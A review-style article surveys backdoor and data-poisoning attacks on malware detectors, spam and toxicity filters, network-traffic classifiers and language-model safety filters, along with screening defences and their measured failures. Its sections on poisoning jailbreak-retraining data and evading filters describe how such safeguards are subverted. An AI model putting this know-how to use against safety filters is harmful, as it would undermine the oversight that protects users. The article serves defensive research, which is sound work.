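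One study trained a neural network on two-thirds of a set of 149,534 Android apps, of which 14,775 were malware from 400 families. The attacker poisoned about 100 benign apps, or 0.1% of the training set. Across ten families, the attack succeeded on 74% to 98% of the attacker's own malware. The same triggers also let through 9% to 66% of other malware, with the highest rates for families that closely resembled other malware. The classifier's performance on clean apps hardly changed.

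Those results are for an attacker who has the full training data and uses the same kind of model as the victim. When the victim used a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, the attack's success rate at 0.1% poisoning stayed at 92% for one family but fell to 20% and 13% for two others. Poisoning 0.5% of the data raised the success rate to at least 75% for all three.

Yang and colleagues then made the changes in real app code, where adding one feature often adds others. The backdoor remained selective for six of the ten families. For the other four, it still protected the attacker's malware at least 90% of the time, but it also protected too much other malware. They checked in emulators that altered apps still ran. They also tested newer variants of the same families, from 2017 to 2020, and found that a trigger could keep working for several years after the poisoning.

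Four defences failed against the selective backdoor. The strongest was MNTD, which trains thousands of models, half of them with random backdoors, and trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on a set of queries. Yang and colleagues measured MNTD's performance by AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

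| Attack on the Android detector | AUC of MNTD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor that protects all malware | 0.96 |
| Severi and colleagues' attack, with editable features | 0.86 |
| Selective backdoor, features only | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Selective backdoor, real code changes | 0.51 to 0.52 |

MNTD did no better when it was given the exact features the attacker could change. STRIP mixes an input with clean ones and checks whether the verdict stays suspiciously stable. In the 2022 version of *Jigsaw Puzzle*, it also did worse against the selective backdoor, with an AUC for recognising triggered inputs of at most 0.49, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary backdoor. The other two defences, Activation Clustering and Neural Cleanse, did not detect the selective backdoor either.

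Yang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to most defences assuming that a trigger works on a whole class, but this may not be the full explanation. To make Severi and colleagues' attack strong enough for the comparison, they raised its poisoning rate to 4%, forty times the default for their own attack, and used a trigger of 80 features. MNTD may have detected that attack because of the heavier poisoning rather than the lack of selectivity. It also missed a supposedly selective backdoor that let through 66% of other malware. Comparing the attacks at equal poisoning rates would help separate the two explanations.

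### Detectors that read raw bytes

Some networks read a program's bytes directly and learn their own features. D'Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues (*Lookin' Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors*, 2023) found that simple triggers worked poorly on such networks when the poisoned files were correctly labeled. They trained MalConv and AvastNet on 500,000 Windows files, then poisoned an update of about 64,000 newer files. Each trigger was a fixed string of random bytes, added where it would not affect how the program ran.

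Against MalConv, the attack success rate never exceeded 8.5%, even when poisoned files made up 30% of the update. The network would have missed about 4% of the same malware after a clean update, so the trigger added little. AvastNet was more vulnerable, but the results were erratic. The success rate peaked at 39% with 5% poisoning and was lower at higher poisoning rates. An attacker would find it hard to poison that much of an update through a public feed.

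The attack's success rate rose sharply, to between 79% and 91% at 30% poisoning, when D'Onghia and colleagues let an insider put the trigger on malware and label it benign. The arithmetic of the logistic classifier suggests why. The classifier initially gives a typical malicious file a 98% probability of being malware, against 1.8% for a typical benign file, so a malicious file falsely labelled benign has more than fifty times as much effect on the trigger's weight. The model also trains on the same combination the attacker will use later, malicious content together with the trigger.

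A model may also miss a simple trigger in raw bytes. In a feature table, a changed value always appears in the same column, where the model can give it a weight directly. A network like MalConv must first build a useful feature from the bytes, and its pooling layers, which keep only part of each region's signal, may discard the trigger. D'Onghia and colleagues suspect that this happened.

But reading raw bytes does not in itself protect a detector. D'Onghia and colleagues also attacked MalConv with a trigger defined by the network's internal features, which many different byte strings can produce. With correct labels and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the detector passed all 4,000 triggered malware files in the test, so the simple attack's failure had much to do with its trigger. This result required the network's exact weights. Without them, the attack succeeded 32% of the time at 9% poisoning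 when the attacker had none of the original training data, and 38% of the time at 3% poisoning when the attacker had a fifth of it.

Other differences make it hard to compare these results with those on feature tables. Severi and colleagues trained their detectors from scratch on poisoned data, whereas D'Onghia and colleagues updated networks already trained on half a million clean files. The feature attacks also used triggers prepared with the help of a model, not random ones. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time on the same files.

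The simple backdoors were also less durable than the stronger kind, and retraining on a small clean dataset removed them. Against the stronger attack, MNTD did little better than guessing, and STRIP could not reliably identify triggered files. D'Onghia and colleagues could train only 400 models for MNTD, fewer than a tenth as many as in the *Jigsaw Puzzle* tests, so their test of that defence was weaker.

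### Strong attacks that are easy or hard to spot

A trigger can be so unusual that the model easily learns it and a data filter easily finds it. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on tree-based detectors. They trained the detectors on 120,000 files from the 2018 version of EMBER and 208,000 64-bit Windows files from *EMBER2024*. They kept the poisoning rate at 1% and the trigger's features fixed, and varied only the values of those features and the benign files that carried them.

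The triggers' success rates ranged from under 3% to over 99%. On the newer files, no trigger exceeded 18% when the poisoned files were chosen at random, but every trigger reached at least 67% when those files were chosen differently. The detector, the amount of poison and the editable features were the same. A low success rate in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that a detector is safe.

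Utomo and colleagues then ran an isolation forest over the training data, a standard anomaly detector that flags examples that a few random splits can separate from the rest. The two strongest triggers on each dataset succeeded 98% to 99% of the time, and the isolation forest found at least 99.7% of their poisoned files. Other triggers were almost as strong and much harder to find. One let through 99% of triggered malware on the newer dataset, while the isolation forest found only 10% of its poisoned files. Another let through 94% on the older dataset, with 6% of its poisoned files found. Two other filters showed broadly the same pattern.

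So the trade-off is loose, and some attacks do well on both measures. The success rates are for detectors trained before any filtering, so they do not show how much of the backdoor would survive once the filter had removed what it found. Utomo and colleagues ran each condition only three times, and some results varied by almost 20 percentage points. They also altered feature tables rather than real files.

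### Adding a drift detector

Malware changes over time, so some owners of malware classifiers add a second model, a drift detector, to pick out files that look unlike the training data for analysts to examine by hand. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested backdoors against a classifier paired with a drift detector. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier called the malware benign and the drift detector did not rank it among the month's 500 most unusual files, out of 6,212 files a month in the Windows data and 4,103 in the Android data.

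The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and used correctly labelled poisoned samples. Against the classifier alone, the largest triggers succeeded between 87% and 100% of the time. When a drift detector was added, using more poisoned samples could lower the overall success rate.

The cause is how some drift detectors represent files. CADE, one of the two systems in the study, uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each file into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. CADE flags files that lie far from the centre of every class in this compressed space. To rebuild many similar poisoned files, the autoencoder has to keep them apart. There is little room near the benign centre, so it moves files with the trigger outwards, where they look more unusual. In one Windows test with a small autoencoder, their average distance from the benign centre doubled as the number of poisoned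 files rose from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, which had more room, the same increase slightly reduced the distance.

This protection was a side effect of the model's limited capacity, so an owner could lose it by installing a bigger one. It also depends on analysts having time to check 500 files and recognising the malware among them. Yang, Lie and Papernot also simplified the retraining by assuming that every newly added file came from the attacker.

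### How much of the success comes from poisoning

Malware that passes a poisoned detector might also have passed a clean one. Yang, Lie and Papernot used the same alterations with and without poisoning, so their results show how much poisoning contributed. On the Windows data, the largest alterations got 96% to 100% of malware past a clean classifier and 91% to 100% past one poisoned with 1,000 files, so poisoning added nothing. Poisoning contributed more when the alteration was small. With the smallest Android trigger, it raised the success rate from about 72% to about 87%.

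Tian and colleagues found the same problem when they reproduced the kinds of trigger that Severi and colleagues had used. With 16 freely chosen features, a clean neural network detected only 19% of the Windows malware carrying one kind of trigger. On Android, with 32 features, a clean network detected less than 14% of the malware for each of the three kinds. Tian and colleagues' own triggers had almost no effect until the researchers poisoned the training data.

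Such cases are evasion, as with Cylance. Severi and colleagues' success rates can include some evasion, because they required the clean model to catch the malware only *before* they added the trigger. The clearest evidence for the effect of poisoning comes from tests like those of Tian and colleagues on Windows files, where poisoning cut detection of the same triggered malware from 100% to almost zero.

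### The results side by side

In the table, "features only" means the researchers calculated the success rate from altered feature tables, even if they separately checked that some altered files worked.

| Study | Dataset | Model | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues | EMBER, Windows | Trees | 1% | 97% | Features only, free choice |
| Severi and colleagues | EMBER, Windows | Trees | 1% | 17–44% in defence tests | Features only, 17 editable; 44–47 of 100 altered malware files still worked |
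| Tian and colleagues | EMBER, Windows | Neural network | 0.01% of benign files | Over 99% | Features only, 16 editable; 81 of 100 altered malware files still worked |
| Yang and colleagues, *Jigsaw Puzzle* | AndroZoo, Android | Neural network | 0.1% | 74–98% on own family | Features only |
| *Jigsaw Puzzle*, three families | AndroZoo, Android | Neural network | 0.1% | 79–93% on own family | Real code changes |
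| D'Onghia and colleagues, simple trigger | Windows files | MalConv, raw bytes | Up to 30% | At most 8.5% | Bytes added to files, correct labels |
| D'Onghia and colleagues, simple trigger | Windows files | AvastNet, raw bytes | 5% | 39% | Bytes added to files, correct labels |
| D'Onghia and colleagues, false labels | Windows files | Both networks | 30% | 79–91% | Needs control of labels |
| D'Onghia and colleagues, internal trigger | Windows files | MalConv, raw bytes | 0.1% | 100% | Needs the network's exact weights |
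| Utomo and colleagues | EMBER 2018 and *EMBER2024*, Windows | Trees | 1% | 3–99% | Features only, 17 or 19 editable |
| Yang, Lie and Papernot, largest triggers | Bodmas, Windows; AndroZoo, Android | Neural network without drift detector | 100–4,000 files | 87–100% | Features only; most of this malware also passed a clean model |

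## What tests on spam, network and language-model filters found

The attacks on malware detectors put altered files into the training set. Owners of text filters seldom train them from scratch, so an attacker can also tamper with the model they download.

### Spam and toxicity filters built on a tampered model

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, altered the weights of BERT, a widely used language model, so that a backdoor would survive fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it as a victim would, training one filter to recognise toxic posts from the OffensEval dataset and another to recognise spam from the Enron email collection. The trigger was rare words added to the text.

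The last column gives each filter's F1 score on clean text, out of 100. F1 combines the share of each class's inputs that the filter finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class.

| Filter | Data available to the attacker | Attack success rate | F1 on clean text (untampered filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | The victim's own training data | 100% | 79.3 (80.2) |
| Toxicity | Similar data from another source | 97–100% | 80.7–80.9 (80.2) |
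| Spam | The victim's own training data | 58% | 98.8 (99.0) |
| Spam | Similar data from another source | 61% | 68.8 (99.0) |

When the same words were added, an untampered filter passed 7% of the toxic posts and 0.4% of the spam, so nearly all of the effect came from the tampering. A cruder version of the attack got 97% of spam through, but it lowered the filter's F1 score to 41, so the owner would have rejected the filter at the first test.

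Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam was harder because the Enron spam is so obvious, repeatedly mentioning drugs and get-rich-quick schemes. This fits the logistic classifier, in which a trigger that cancels ordinary evidence fails against unusually strong evidence. Trigger length does not explain the difference, since it was about 9% of the average message's length in both cases. More carefully written spam might have been easier to get through, but Kurita and colleagues did not test any.

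The attack's success also depended on the victim's fine-tuning settings. With larger adjustments to the weights at each step and smaller batches, the success rate on toxic posts fell to between 82% and 91% when the attacker lacked the victim's data, but stayed at 100% when the attacker had it. On film reviews, where the attacker wanted negative reviews to be read as positive, the same change cut the success rate from 100% to 63%. These settings also lowered the filters' performance on clean text by a point or two, and the spam filter could not be trained with them.

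Kurita and colleagues also searched for the trigger in the finished filters by adding each word in the vocabulary to sample texts and recording how often the classification flipped. In the toxicity filter, the trigger words stood out because they were rare but flipped the classification unusually often. They were harder to pick out in the spam filter, where the backdoor was weaker. This kind of scan could also miss a trigger that needs several words together.

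Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, ran a similar search on newer models. They built about 800 backdoored language models, including filters that label prompts safe or unsafe, and tried about 24,000 random pieces of vocabulary along with the real trigger. The results for the filters depended on which of six base models they had used:

- In three, the trigger got 83% to 100% of harmful prompts labelled safe and stood out clearly.
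- In the fourth, 97% of the random candidates also flipped the verdict, so the trigger's first place in the ranking meant nothing.
- In the fifth, 22 other candidates ranked above the trigger.
- The sixth resisted the attack, and even its strongest backdoor worked only 15% of the time.

In this search, Hughes and colleagues always included the real trigger among the candidates and placed each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Even with this help, which an owner would not have, no method they tried found every backdoor. They point out that a model that so many random strings can fool is itself suspicious, so an owner has reason to reject it without knowing the trigger.

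### Network traffic

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi, Boboila and colleagues extended the clean-label approach from malware to network traffic. They used three public datasets, the main one containing about nine million connections recorded on a university network. Some of these connections came from a botnet, a group of infected machines under remote control. The detector received statistics for each machine over 30-second windows, such as the number of connections and the amount of data sent, rather than individual packets.

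The attacker could add connections to benign traffic but could not remove or change existing ones. Against a tree-based detector, the attack succeeded up to 70% of the time with 0.1% of the training data poisoned, and 95% of the time with 1% poisoned. A neural network was more resistant, and the attack succeeded from about 40% to just over 70% of the time, depending on the trigger. The earlier malware study by the same lead author had also found a neural network more resistant than a tree-based detector.

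The attack affected results on clean traffic more than the malware attacks affected results on clean files. The detectors' F1 scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) changed by up to 0.037 on average. The clean tree-based detector scored 0.959 on the botnet data, so a careful owner might notice a drop of 0.037.

The attack did much worse when the detector learned its own features. This detector used an autoencoder to compress blocks of 100 connections and a neural network to classify the result. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack's success rate was 6.6%, even though the trigger filled half of each block that carried it. The success rate reached 63% with 10% poisoned, but an attacker would find it hard to supply that much of the training data. The autoencoder may discard much of the trigger. D'Onghia and colleagues suspected the same of malware detectors that read raw bytes.

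Severi and colleagues also ran an isolation forest, an anomaly detector, over the poisoned traffic. They trained it only on clean data, which should have helped, but its F1 score for finding poisoned examples never exceeded 0.02. Poisoned traffic consists of ordinary connections in an unusual combination, and busy networks produce many unusual combinations on their own.

Some of these triggers might not work on a live network. One kind came from a statistical model of traffic that could generate connections that break the rules of TCP, the protocol most internet connections use. Connections that depend on each other could also fall into different time windows, so the intended pattern would not appear in the detector's input. The success rates for botnet traffic come from only 200 test examples per dataset and varied considerably between runs. As in the malware study, some of the successes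 may have been evasion rather than an effect of the backdoor.

### What a language-model filter does

A filter in front of a language model reads each prompt and decides whether the model should answer it. It is mainly meant to catch requests for dangerous help and prompts worded to get around the model's safety training (jailbreaks). Many systems also check the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such pair of filters. Their developers wrote a "constitution" that lists which kinds of content to allow and which to block, and had a language model generate training examples from it. When a new threat appears, they can change the constitution and generate new examples.

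Attackers adapted to this design by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that meant nothing without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built a two-stage filter that reads the prompt and answer together. The first stage works like the logistic classifier described earlier, except that its features are numbers taken from inside the language model as it writes the answer. This stage needs little enough compute to run on all traffic. In a month's trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combined the two stages' scores to reach a verdict, and flagged 0.05% of queries.

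People hired to break this system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. That is good evidence that the system resists evasion, but little evidence of whether it has a backdoor, because testers who do not know the trigger would miss it.

Companies retrain these filters often because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it expects people to find more and will need to improve its defences rapidly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much quick retraining can help. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak and had a language model write many variations. They then trained the filter on these variations and on harmless prompts. This cut the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by 99.6%, and that of modified versions by 93.6%, with little increase in refusals of harmless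 prompts.

### Poisoning the retraining, and attempts to stop it

When a filter is retrained on jailbreaks it has caught, attackers write some of its training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attackers could exploit this. With 1% of the training data poisoned, up to 96% of harmful queries carrying the trigger passed the retrained filter. For one trigger that was also tested on a filter retrained on clean data, 87% of these queries passed the poisoned filter, compared with 6% for the clean one. The attacker could influence only examples labelled unsafe, so controlling the labels and the harmless examples did not protect the filter. The experiment measured only what the filter let through, not whether a language model behind it would have given a harmful answer.

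A second attack caused false alarms. It made the filter block harmless questions on a chosen subject, including 98% of questions about professional law.

Huang and colleagues tried two defences. The first was a screening model that inspected each submitted jailbreak before the generator used it. It missed 10.3% of poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. The miss rate varied with the kind of poison and reached 24.1% for the hardest kind to detect.

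In their set-up, the generator received 300 submissions of the kind the attacker could tamper with, and poisoning 18 of them was enough to reach the 1% rate. At the average miss rate, about two of the 18 would get past the screen. Huang and colleagues did not retrain a filter on what remained, so it is unclear whether the backdoor would still work. An attacker who could send more submissions might make up for the losses. The screen would also flag about 11 of every 300 clean submissions, so if attacks are rare, most of the submissions it flags will be clean.

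Huang and colleagues also tried removing the poison from flagged submissions instead of discarding them. Of the poisoned submissions that the screen caught, 35% were left empty and 56% still contained fragments of the poison, so about 9% had neither problem. Discarding the submissions is simpler, but every poisoned one is also a working jailbreak that the filter should be trained on.

The second defence replaced the generator with Meta SecAlign, a language model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. This cut the false-alarm attack on law questions from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues did not test it against the backdoor. They found that poisoned data could still install a backdoor if it entered the training set without passing through the generator, so hardening the generator would not prevent every backdoor attack.

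The researchers warn that they tested only fixed, handwritten attacks. An attacker who adapted to the defence could do much better, and others have already broken several such defences, including Meta SecAlign. The 10.3% and 0% results therefore apply to attacks that were not adapted to the defences.

Other defences also have drawbacks. A more specialised generator might be harder to manipulate but would probably write less useful variations. Checking the generator's output requires a definition of a proper jailbreak, and a strict definition would remove the variety that makes retraining effective. Adding harmless examples may not help much unless they vastly outnumber the rest, and that many could slow the filter's adaptation to real attacks. Huang and colleagues conclude that a filter cannot adapt quickly, generalise well and resist poisoned data all at once. Their experiments show that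 these aims conflict in current designs but do not prove that they must conflict in every design.

In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of poisoned examples was enough to install a backdoor, whatever the size of the training set. This casts doubt on diluting poisoned data with clean data as a defense. An employee may have more direct access to the training data than any outsider, and Bowers and colleagues recommend that AI companies restrict internal access to it. Automated review of every example, or a second person's review of each change, might also catch poisoned examples, but they did not test either safeguard.

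A company can limit the damage by using other safeguards alongside the filter. Anthropic describes the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model as one part of a system that also includes access controls, safety training and after-the-fact monitoring. Such monitoring could also find prompts containing the trigger, which could be correctly labelled and used to retrain the filter.

### How the domains differ

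The table compares the usual sources of training data and labels, and the freedom an attacker has to change an input without spoiling it.

| Detector | Who supplies the data | Who assigns the labels | How freely an attacker can alter an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Mostly the public, through upload services | Antivirus products or analysts | Little, because the program must still run |
| Spam and toxicity | People who write messages; an outside supplier often provides the base model | The filter's owner, its users or a dataset's publisher | Freely, if the message still makes sense |
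| Network traffic | Machines on the monitored network, or a public dataset | The network's owner or the dataset's publisher | The attacker can add connections but must follow network protocols |
| Language-model prompts | The developer's own generator, and users whose jailbreaks are caught | The developer, largely automatically | Freely, if the language model still understands the request |

Controlling the labels gives these detectors limited protection. The attacks on malware and network detectors worked with correct labels, and the attack on language-model filters worked through the unsafe class alone. In the spam and toxicity tests, the backdoor was already in the downloaded model, so the owner's labels had no effect on whether it was planted.

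How far a laboratory success rate can be trusted depends partly on how freely an attacker can alter a real input. Many of the malware figures come from altering tables of features rather than the files themselves, whereas researchers in the text experiments added the trigger to actual messages and prompts. But altering text can also make a model's answers less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised science questions using two jailbreak methods, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A trigger that leaves the request readable might reduce accuracy much less.

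## Screening the training data

An owner can look for poisoned examples in the training data, remove them and retrain. When only 1% of the examples are poisoned, a filter needs some property that those examples share and clean ones lack. Each method assumes a different property. Several of the best-known methods come from image recognition, where the early attacks gave poisoned examples false labels.

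### Looking inside a trained network

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, started from the idea that a poisoned network uses different features to put clean and poisoned images in the same class. It recognises an ordinary speed-limit sign by its own features, but a stop sign with a false "speed limit" label by the features of a stop sign plus the trigger. This difference should appear in the network's activations, the numbers that its internal units produce for each input. Activation clustering works as follows:

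1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Within each class, compress the activations to about ten numbers per example.
4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearer of two centres.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data. Chen and colleagues got the best results by retraining without the suspect cluster and checking how the new model classified it. If the model classified most of the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, the cluster was poisoned. A quicker test compares the clusters' sizes, since clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and at worst 70 to 30. When 10% of a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned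 from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images.

All of that poison had false labels. In a clean-label attack on a malware detector, the poisoned files really are benign, so a model retrained without them would usually still classify them as benign, and they would pass the retraining test. Varied benign software could also split into two groups for reasons unrelated to poison. Chen and colleagues tested mixed classes, including one that combined 7s, 8s and 9s, and still found nearly all the poison. They suggest that the network had to learn to distinguish the poison's true class from the target class, but not 7s from 8s. That explanation doesn't apply when the poisoned and clean files belong to the same class.

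Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also used a network's internal representation, but looked for a direction in which the poisoned examples stand out. For each class, let $r_i$ be the list of activations for example $i$ and $\bar r$ the class average. Subtracting the average from every example centres the data. The top singular vector $v$ of the centred data is the direction in which the examples vary most, and each example's outlier score is its squared projection onto that direction:

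$$\tau_i = \big((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The owner removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains from scratch. The owner needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, because the method removes 1.5 times that many from every class.

The method assumes that the poisoned group's average lies far from the clean group's. If poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class, it adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ times the squared distance between the two averages to the variance along the line that joins them. When this addition is large enough, $v$ points roughly along that line. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups, with an error share below $\varepsilon$ in each, if

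$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction. With 5% poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart. For 30 files among 300,000, the amount that Tian and colleagues used against EMBER, the distance is about 245σ. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so the filter may work at shorter distances, but small amounts of poison are harder for it to find.

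Tran and colleagues tested the filter on classes of 5,000 small photographs with 250 or 500 poisoned images added. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst case it left 57 of 250, but the attack success rate after retraining still fell from 74% to 2%. The same calculation failed when applied to raw pixels.

These images also had false labels, whereas the poisoned images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) look like ordinary, correctly labelled members of the target class. The paper tested the spectral signatures filter on them. The filter was given the class to search and could flag 135 images to find 100 poisoned ones. It found none in most of the tests and almost half in one.

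Both methods also failed on a neural network that detects botnet traffic, as Severi, Boboila and colleagues found in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. When 0.5% of the training data (714 examples) was poisoned, the 1,000 examples that spectral signatures ranked as most suspicious included an average of 4.8 poisoned ones. A random sample of 1,000 would have included about five. Activation clustering failed to identify the poison at every poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers suspect that small networks of this kind represent data differently from the image networks the methods were designed for.

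### Isolation forests

An isolation forest works on a table of features, so it also suits tree-based detectors. It builds many random trees, each from a small random sample of the data. At every step, a tree picks a feature at random, picks a random cut-off between that feature's lowest and highest values, and divides the sample in two. It continues until it has isolated each example or reached a depth limit. An example's anomaly score is

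$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)},$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate it and $c(n)$ is the typical number for a sample of size $n$. For a sample of 256, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A file that takes four splits scores 0.76, and one that takes the typical number scores 0.5.

Screening with an isolation forest relies on poisoned files having unusual values, so that few splits are needed to separate them from the rest. The results depend heavily on the choice of features. In their 2021 malware study, Severi and colleagues found only about 1% of the poisoned Windows files when they gave the forest all 2,351 features, probably because a random split had a 0.7% chance of using one of the 17 that the attacker could edit. They therefore kept only the 32 features that mattered most to the classifier.

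### Six thousand poisoned files among 300,000

Using that reduced table, Severi and colleagues compared three filters on EMBER's benign files, 6,000 of which carried a trigger. The filters were an isolation forest, a version of spectral signatures adapted to the 32 features, and HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of similar files and replaced activation clustering. They assumed that the defender had a small set of trusted files and knew that the attacker would target influential features. The results table covers the tree-based detector with two triggers, one with unusual values and one that resembled ordinary software.

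| Trigger | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Good files removed | Attack success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 41%, 0.8% |
| Unusual | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 41%, 29% |
| Unusual | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 41%, 26% |
| Resembling ordinary software | Isolation forest | 204 | 8,927 | 17%, 16% |
| Resembling ordinary software | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 17%, 21% |
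| Resembling ordinary software | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 17%, 16% |

Spectral signatures removed 15% of the benign files by design. Deleting 15% at random would have caught about 900 of the 6,000 poisoned files, slightly fewer than the filter's better result of 962 and far more than its worse result of 328. The isolation forest discarded about 3% of the benign files and caught 204 poisoned ones, close to the 180 expected from random deletion. Against the better-hidden trigger, none of the three filters beat random deletion by a useful margin.

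Changes in the attack success rate can also be misleading. On the neural network, spectral signatures removed 904 of the files with the better-hidden trigger, again about as many as expected by chance, yet the success rate fell from 15% to 3%. Retraining on a smaller dataset may have caused much of that drop.

The isolation forest worked, but it also removed 11,184 good files, nearly 4% of the benign half, because they were unusual. A detector needs examples of uncommon legitimate software to avoid flagging it as malicious. Severi and colleagues did not report the false positive rate after filtering.

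In 2021 the trigger that evaded the filters was weak, but when Utomo and colleagues tested the same kind of trigger with a different choice of poisoned files, it succeeded 87% of the time on EMBER 2018. The isolation forest found none of the poison. Their version of spectral signatures did better than the 2021 one, finding 59% to 98% of the poison for the two strongest triggers while removing only 2% of the data. One possible reason is that they first put the features on a common scale, since otherwise the direction of greatest variation may follow the feature with the largest numbers. But the filter found only 1% to 10% of the poison for two triggers that were nearly as strong.

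### Starting from the files most likely to be clean

In 2024 the lead author of the malware study and a larger team published a defence designed for security data. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, an earlier and longer version of the botnet paper, reasoned that clean-label poison must be somewhere in the benign class and that a stealthy attacker will add little of it. The procedure builds up a set of files that it treats as clean:

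1. Keep only the features that matter most to a simple decision tree. The researchers kept 16 of about 2,300 for malware and 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic.
2. Group the benign examples into clusters of similar ones, without fixing the number of clusters in advance.
3. Treat the largest cluster and all the malicious examples as clean, and train a model on them.
4. Measure the model's average error on each remaining cluster, add the 5% of clusters with the lowest error to the clean set, and retrain.
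5. Repeat until the clean set includes 80% of the clusters.
6. Discard the remaining clusters, or "patch" them by overwriting their most important features with values from the clean set.

A model's error on a poisoned cluster tends to stay high until that cluster joins the training data, and then drops sharply. Instead of using the fixed 80% cut-off, a refined version of the method flags clusters whose drop in error is at least two standard deviations from the average change.

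The table shows the refined version's results on a tenth of EMBER with a tree-based detector. Each figure is an average of two runs per attack. The unusual triggers are the two kinds from the 2021 study that the isolation forest could find.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate, no defence | After discarding | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 1% | 34% | 7% | 36% |
| Unusual | 2% | 59% | 6% | 47% |
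| Resembling ordinary software | 1% | 9% | 2% | 36% |
| Resembling ordinary software | 2% | 19% | 1% | 36% |

At 4% poisoning, discarding cut the success of the better-hidden trigger from 49% to 1.5%, which none of the 2021 filters could have been expected to do. Patching made that trigger more effective at both poisoning rates in the table, but it kept false positives lower, at about 1.7% compared with 2% to 2.4% after discarding. Both methods' false positive rates are far above the 0.1% limit that malware detectors often have to meet.

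On botnet traffic, the fixed cut-off worked well for a tree-based detector. Without a defence, the stronger attack succeeded 51% to 88% of the time, depending on the poisoning rate. Discarding reduced this to between 0% and 6.5%, and the F1 score on clean traffic ranged from 86% to 97%. The procedure can run with any type of model, but it worked much less well for the neural network, whose F1 score after filtering was only 46% to 65%. Between 11% and 32% of the poison remained in the network's training data.

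The defender needs no trusted data, which helps because checking security data requires experts. The method mainly needs computing time, since reaching the 80% mark takes about 16 rounds of retraining. It also assumes that the trigger uses influential features, that the largest benign cluster is clean, and that no poison has a malicious label. The last assumption does not hold for some language-model filters. Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in such a filter through examples labelled unsafe, and a screen of the submissions missed about a tenth of the poison.

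Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt, for example by using less influential features. They expect this to weaken the attack but did not test it.

### Disagreement and speed of learning

In nested training, the owner trains many models on different subsets of the data and compares their outputs to find examples whose classification is unstable. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) explain in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that these models tend to disagree more about poisoned examples than about legitimate ones. This may be because some of the models have not learned the trigger. In the logistic classifier, a borderline poisoned file's probability of being malicious is 0.09% if the model has learned the trigger and 27% if it has not. A clean file's score does not depend on the trigger, so it changes much less.

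In *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022) applied nested training to two kinds of model trained on poisoned EMBER data. Accuracy on triggered malware rose from 3.42% to 93.2%. The triggered files also often evaded unpoisoned models, and nested training raised those models' accuracy on them from 3.57% to 93.2%. Removing poison cannot explain the second improvement, so some of the first may also come from how the method trains the detector. Nested training gives no mathematical guarantee, unlike some methods that train on separate partitions of the data. Severi and colleagues say it also requires a lot of computation and reduces the model's performance.

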